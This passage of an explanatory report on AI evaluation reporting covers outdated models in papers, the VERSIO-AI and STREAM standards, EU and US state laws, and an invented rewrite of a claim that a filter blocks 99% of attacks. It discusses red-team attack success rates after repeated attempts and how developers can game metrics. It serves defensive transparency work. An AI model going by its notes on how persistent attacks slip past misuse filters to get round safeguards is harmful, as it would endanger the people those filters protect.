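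The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the gap equals about ten months of progress. It was also widening by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers don't give one, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 3.83 points if they assumed a full year and 14.84 if they assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. Researchers who record the date may also take more care over which model they choose, so the gap in the other papers could well be larger.

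Naming an old model in the abstract would keep it from misleading readers, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions in terms of AI as a whole. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode off, and might reject a tool that works. The same mistake could make officials too relaxed about a dangerous ability that newer models have. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any experiments with better models, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change.

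VERSIO-AI is their proposed remedy, a checklist of 13 items. Under the version in the paper, a journal would reject a paper outright if it failed any of three:

- the exact version of the model
- a claim that fits the model tested, so that a paper on a small model doesn't describe its results as the state of the art
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

This would add about two sentences to a typical paper. The other ten items include the tools available to the model and the number of runs per question. A different rule, in a separate specification for the checklist, would have a journal reject papers that omit the model version or the date of testing. The date seems at least as important as the second item, because without it a reader can't tell how outdated the model was.

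### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess their risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories to its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the most serious risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could probably reconstruct most denominators from this material, but the public gets at most a summary.

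California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers choose which figures go into the summary, but the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break the law, for example, by announcing that attacks on its bioweapons safeguards succeed 1% of the time and leaving out that most attackers who tried 100 times got through. A court would have to decide, and the law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

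Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

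Neither the EU code nor any of these state laws appears to prescribe a denominator, a number of attempts or a false-alarm rate for published figures. Pieces Technologies has stricter duties on this point than the largest AI developers, because its settlement with Texas requires it to define and explain any metric it advertises.

Government guidance is more specific but voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In another publication, NIST points out that an accuracy figure can describe either performance on the test questions themselves or performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 70 of 100 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 70%, but its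 accuracy on the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. A report that gives an uncertainty range should therefore state which kind of accuracy the range applies to.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces guidance from NAAIMES, a ten-member network of government AI institutes that includes the US, the UK and the EU. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. Attack success rates and rates of cheating by agents are therefore largely outside its scope, although NAAIMES says that many of the practices also apply to agents.

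NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February on a further draft, about measuring how much a model helps people with a task. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House kept both the document and the testing metrics secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework called for any of these counts.

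### Matching rules to flattering choices

The table pairs each choice that can inflate a system's results with the information that would reveal it. It covers only the four standards, because the laws don't go into this much detail.

| Flattering choice | What to publish | Standards that cover it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only one kind of error | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections | None | False alarms |
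| Publishing the best of several runs or versions | The number of runs and versions tried | STREAM and VERSIO-AI, for runs | Versions that the developer tried but didn't report |
| Leaving out tasks | The excluded tasks and the reason | STREAM | The score if excluded tasks count as failures |
| Testing on convenient cases | The test population and how the developer chose it | STREAM and EvalCards, in part | How the test cases compare with real use |
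| Picking a convenient threshold | The threshold, who set it and when | STREAM, for test scores that signal danger | The threshold at which a filter raises an alert |
| Reporting only one attempt count | Results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts | STREAM, in part (average and best scores) | A fixed set of attempt counts |
| Treating chance differences as real | An uncertainty range | STREAM | Whether the range applies beyond the questions tested |
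| Choosing the metric afterwards | A dated plan that names the metric | STREAM and Evaluation Cards, in part | Any duty to register a plan |

STREAM covers the most rows, but only for one kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. That would still leave the first row empty, because a test of what a model knows has no alarms. Companies also publish figures for the filters and refusals meant to stop misuse, and a standard for those figures would have to cover false alarms from the start.

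The second row is the hardest to enforce because nobody outside the company can see that it tested 27 versions and mentioned one, whereas any reader can see that a report gives no uncertainty range. Someone with access to the company's records would have to confirm how many versions were tested.

### Rewriting "our filter blocks 99% of attacks"

Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks 99% of attacks. A statement that follows every row of the table might read like this, with all the numbers invented:

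> We tested version 4 of our misuse filter, which is now in use, at the alert threshold our safety team set in March. We picked this version after trying five on a separate set of attacks. Before the final test, we gave an outside auditor our plan and our choice of metrics. Professional testers from another company attacked the filter 100 times in each of 200 scenarios. It blocked 19,800 of the 20,000 attempts (99.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.7% to 99.3%). At least one attack got through within 10 attempts in 17 scenarios (8.5%), and within 100 attempts in 60 scenarios (30%, interval 24% to 37%). We left out 12 other scenarios because our software failed. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the 30% to 34%. In June, the filter flagged 1.2 million of 300 million requests from ordinary users. Our reviewers checked a random 1,000 of these flags and judged 970 to be wrong,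 which suggests about 39,000 false flags a day. They also checked 10,000 random requests that the filter had not flagged, and found no attacks.

The report still includes the 99% figure, but a security engineer can now see that a persistent attacker would get through in almost a third of the scenarios. A user can work out that the filter wrongly flags about one request in 260, and the company's managers can see that 97% of the flags are wrong.

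The last sentence of the statement is less reassuring than it sounds. Even with no attacks found among the 10,000 unflagged requests checked, attacks could make up as much as 0.03% of all unflagged requests (3 divided by the number checked). That would be about 90,000 missed attacks in June, compared with about 36,000 that the filter correctly flagged, so the hit rate on real traffic could be as low as 29%. To show that the filter missed no more than about 9,000 attacks, the company would have to check 100,000 unflagged requests and find none.

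Three paragraphs are too long for an advertisement. A fair short version would be that the filter blocked 99% of single attempts in tests, that attackers with 100 tries got through in 30% of scenarios, and that the filter wrongly flags one request in 260. The full statement could go in the system card.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some details would clearly help attackers. A full set of questions about making a pathogen could teach somebody how to make one, and a list of the prompts that defeated a filter would show others how to defeat it. But most of the table consists of counts, and it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a test had 200 scenarios or that the developer ran it five times. The success rate after 100 attempts might encourage some people to keep trying, though determined attackers will probably do that anyway.

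STREAM lets companies give dangerous details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party instead. Companies can also black out parts of an example question, as OpenAI has done. The company in the invented statement could give the auditor the filter's exact threshold and publish only who set it and when.

Confidential disclosure also helps with hidden selection, because an auditor with access to the company's records can count the versions the company tried. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could reveal such selection if the auditors look for it. However, readers then have to trust an auditor whom the developer may be paying. The auditor's statement would be more useful if it listed what the auditor saw and which figures the auditor recalculated.

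### Cost and speed

Reporting what a company has already done takes little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. They also hope a template would save time for safety teams, which often work to very tight release schedules.

Collecting new data costs more. Running every attack 100 times instead of once takes up to 100 times as much computing. In the invented example, reviewers checked 11,000 requests, which would take about 370 hours at two minutes each. A large developer can easily afford this for a filter that handles 300 million requests a month, but a university group or a small company may not be able to. A sensible rule would require everyone to disclose how many attempts they tested, but require tests with 100 attempts only from large developers that advertise their safeguards.

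Anthropic published detailed system cards for new models in July, September and November 2026, so frequent releases don't prevent a company from writing long reports. They may leave less time to think about the results, though. STREAM asks developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before release, which would at least show readers when a company had rushed. Naming the metrics in advance should save time, because nobody has to argue at the end about which figure to use.

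### Box-ticking and new metrics to game

A company can fill in every field and still mislead, for example by describing its test population as "a range of realistic attacks" without saying which attacks it tested. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as whether anybody reviewed the answer key independently. That helps, but someone still has to reject vague answers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark for Evaluation Cards. Experience in medicine suggests that authors often skip even important items unless an editor insists on them.

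Companies could also game a disclosure score. STREAM gives all 28 of its criteria the same weight, so a company could advertise that it meets 25 of them while leaving out the three most revealing. Hiding the number of questions would lower its score no more than making no prediction about its next model. A short list of compulsory items would be harder to exploit. For a claim about a safeguard, that list should include the number of attempts and the counts of false positives and false negatives.

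Developers will also adapt to whatever measure a rule prescribes. If they have to report the attack success rate after 100 attempts, they could choose scenarios in which attacks nearly always fail. If they have to report their filter's precision, they could raise it by telling reviewers to count borderline requests as attacks. Requiring several counts makes this harder, because a company that raised its filter's threshold to reduce false flags would also have to report the extra attacks that got through. But a company could still choose easy scenarios, so somebody other than the developer has to write the attacks and change them regularly.
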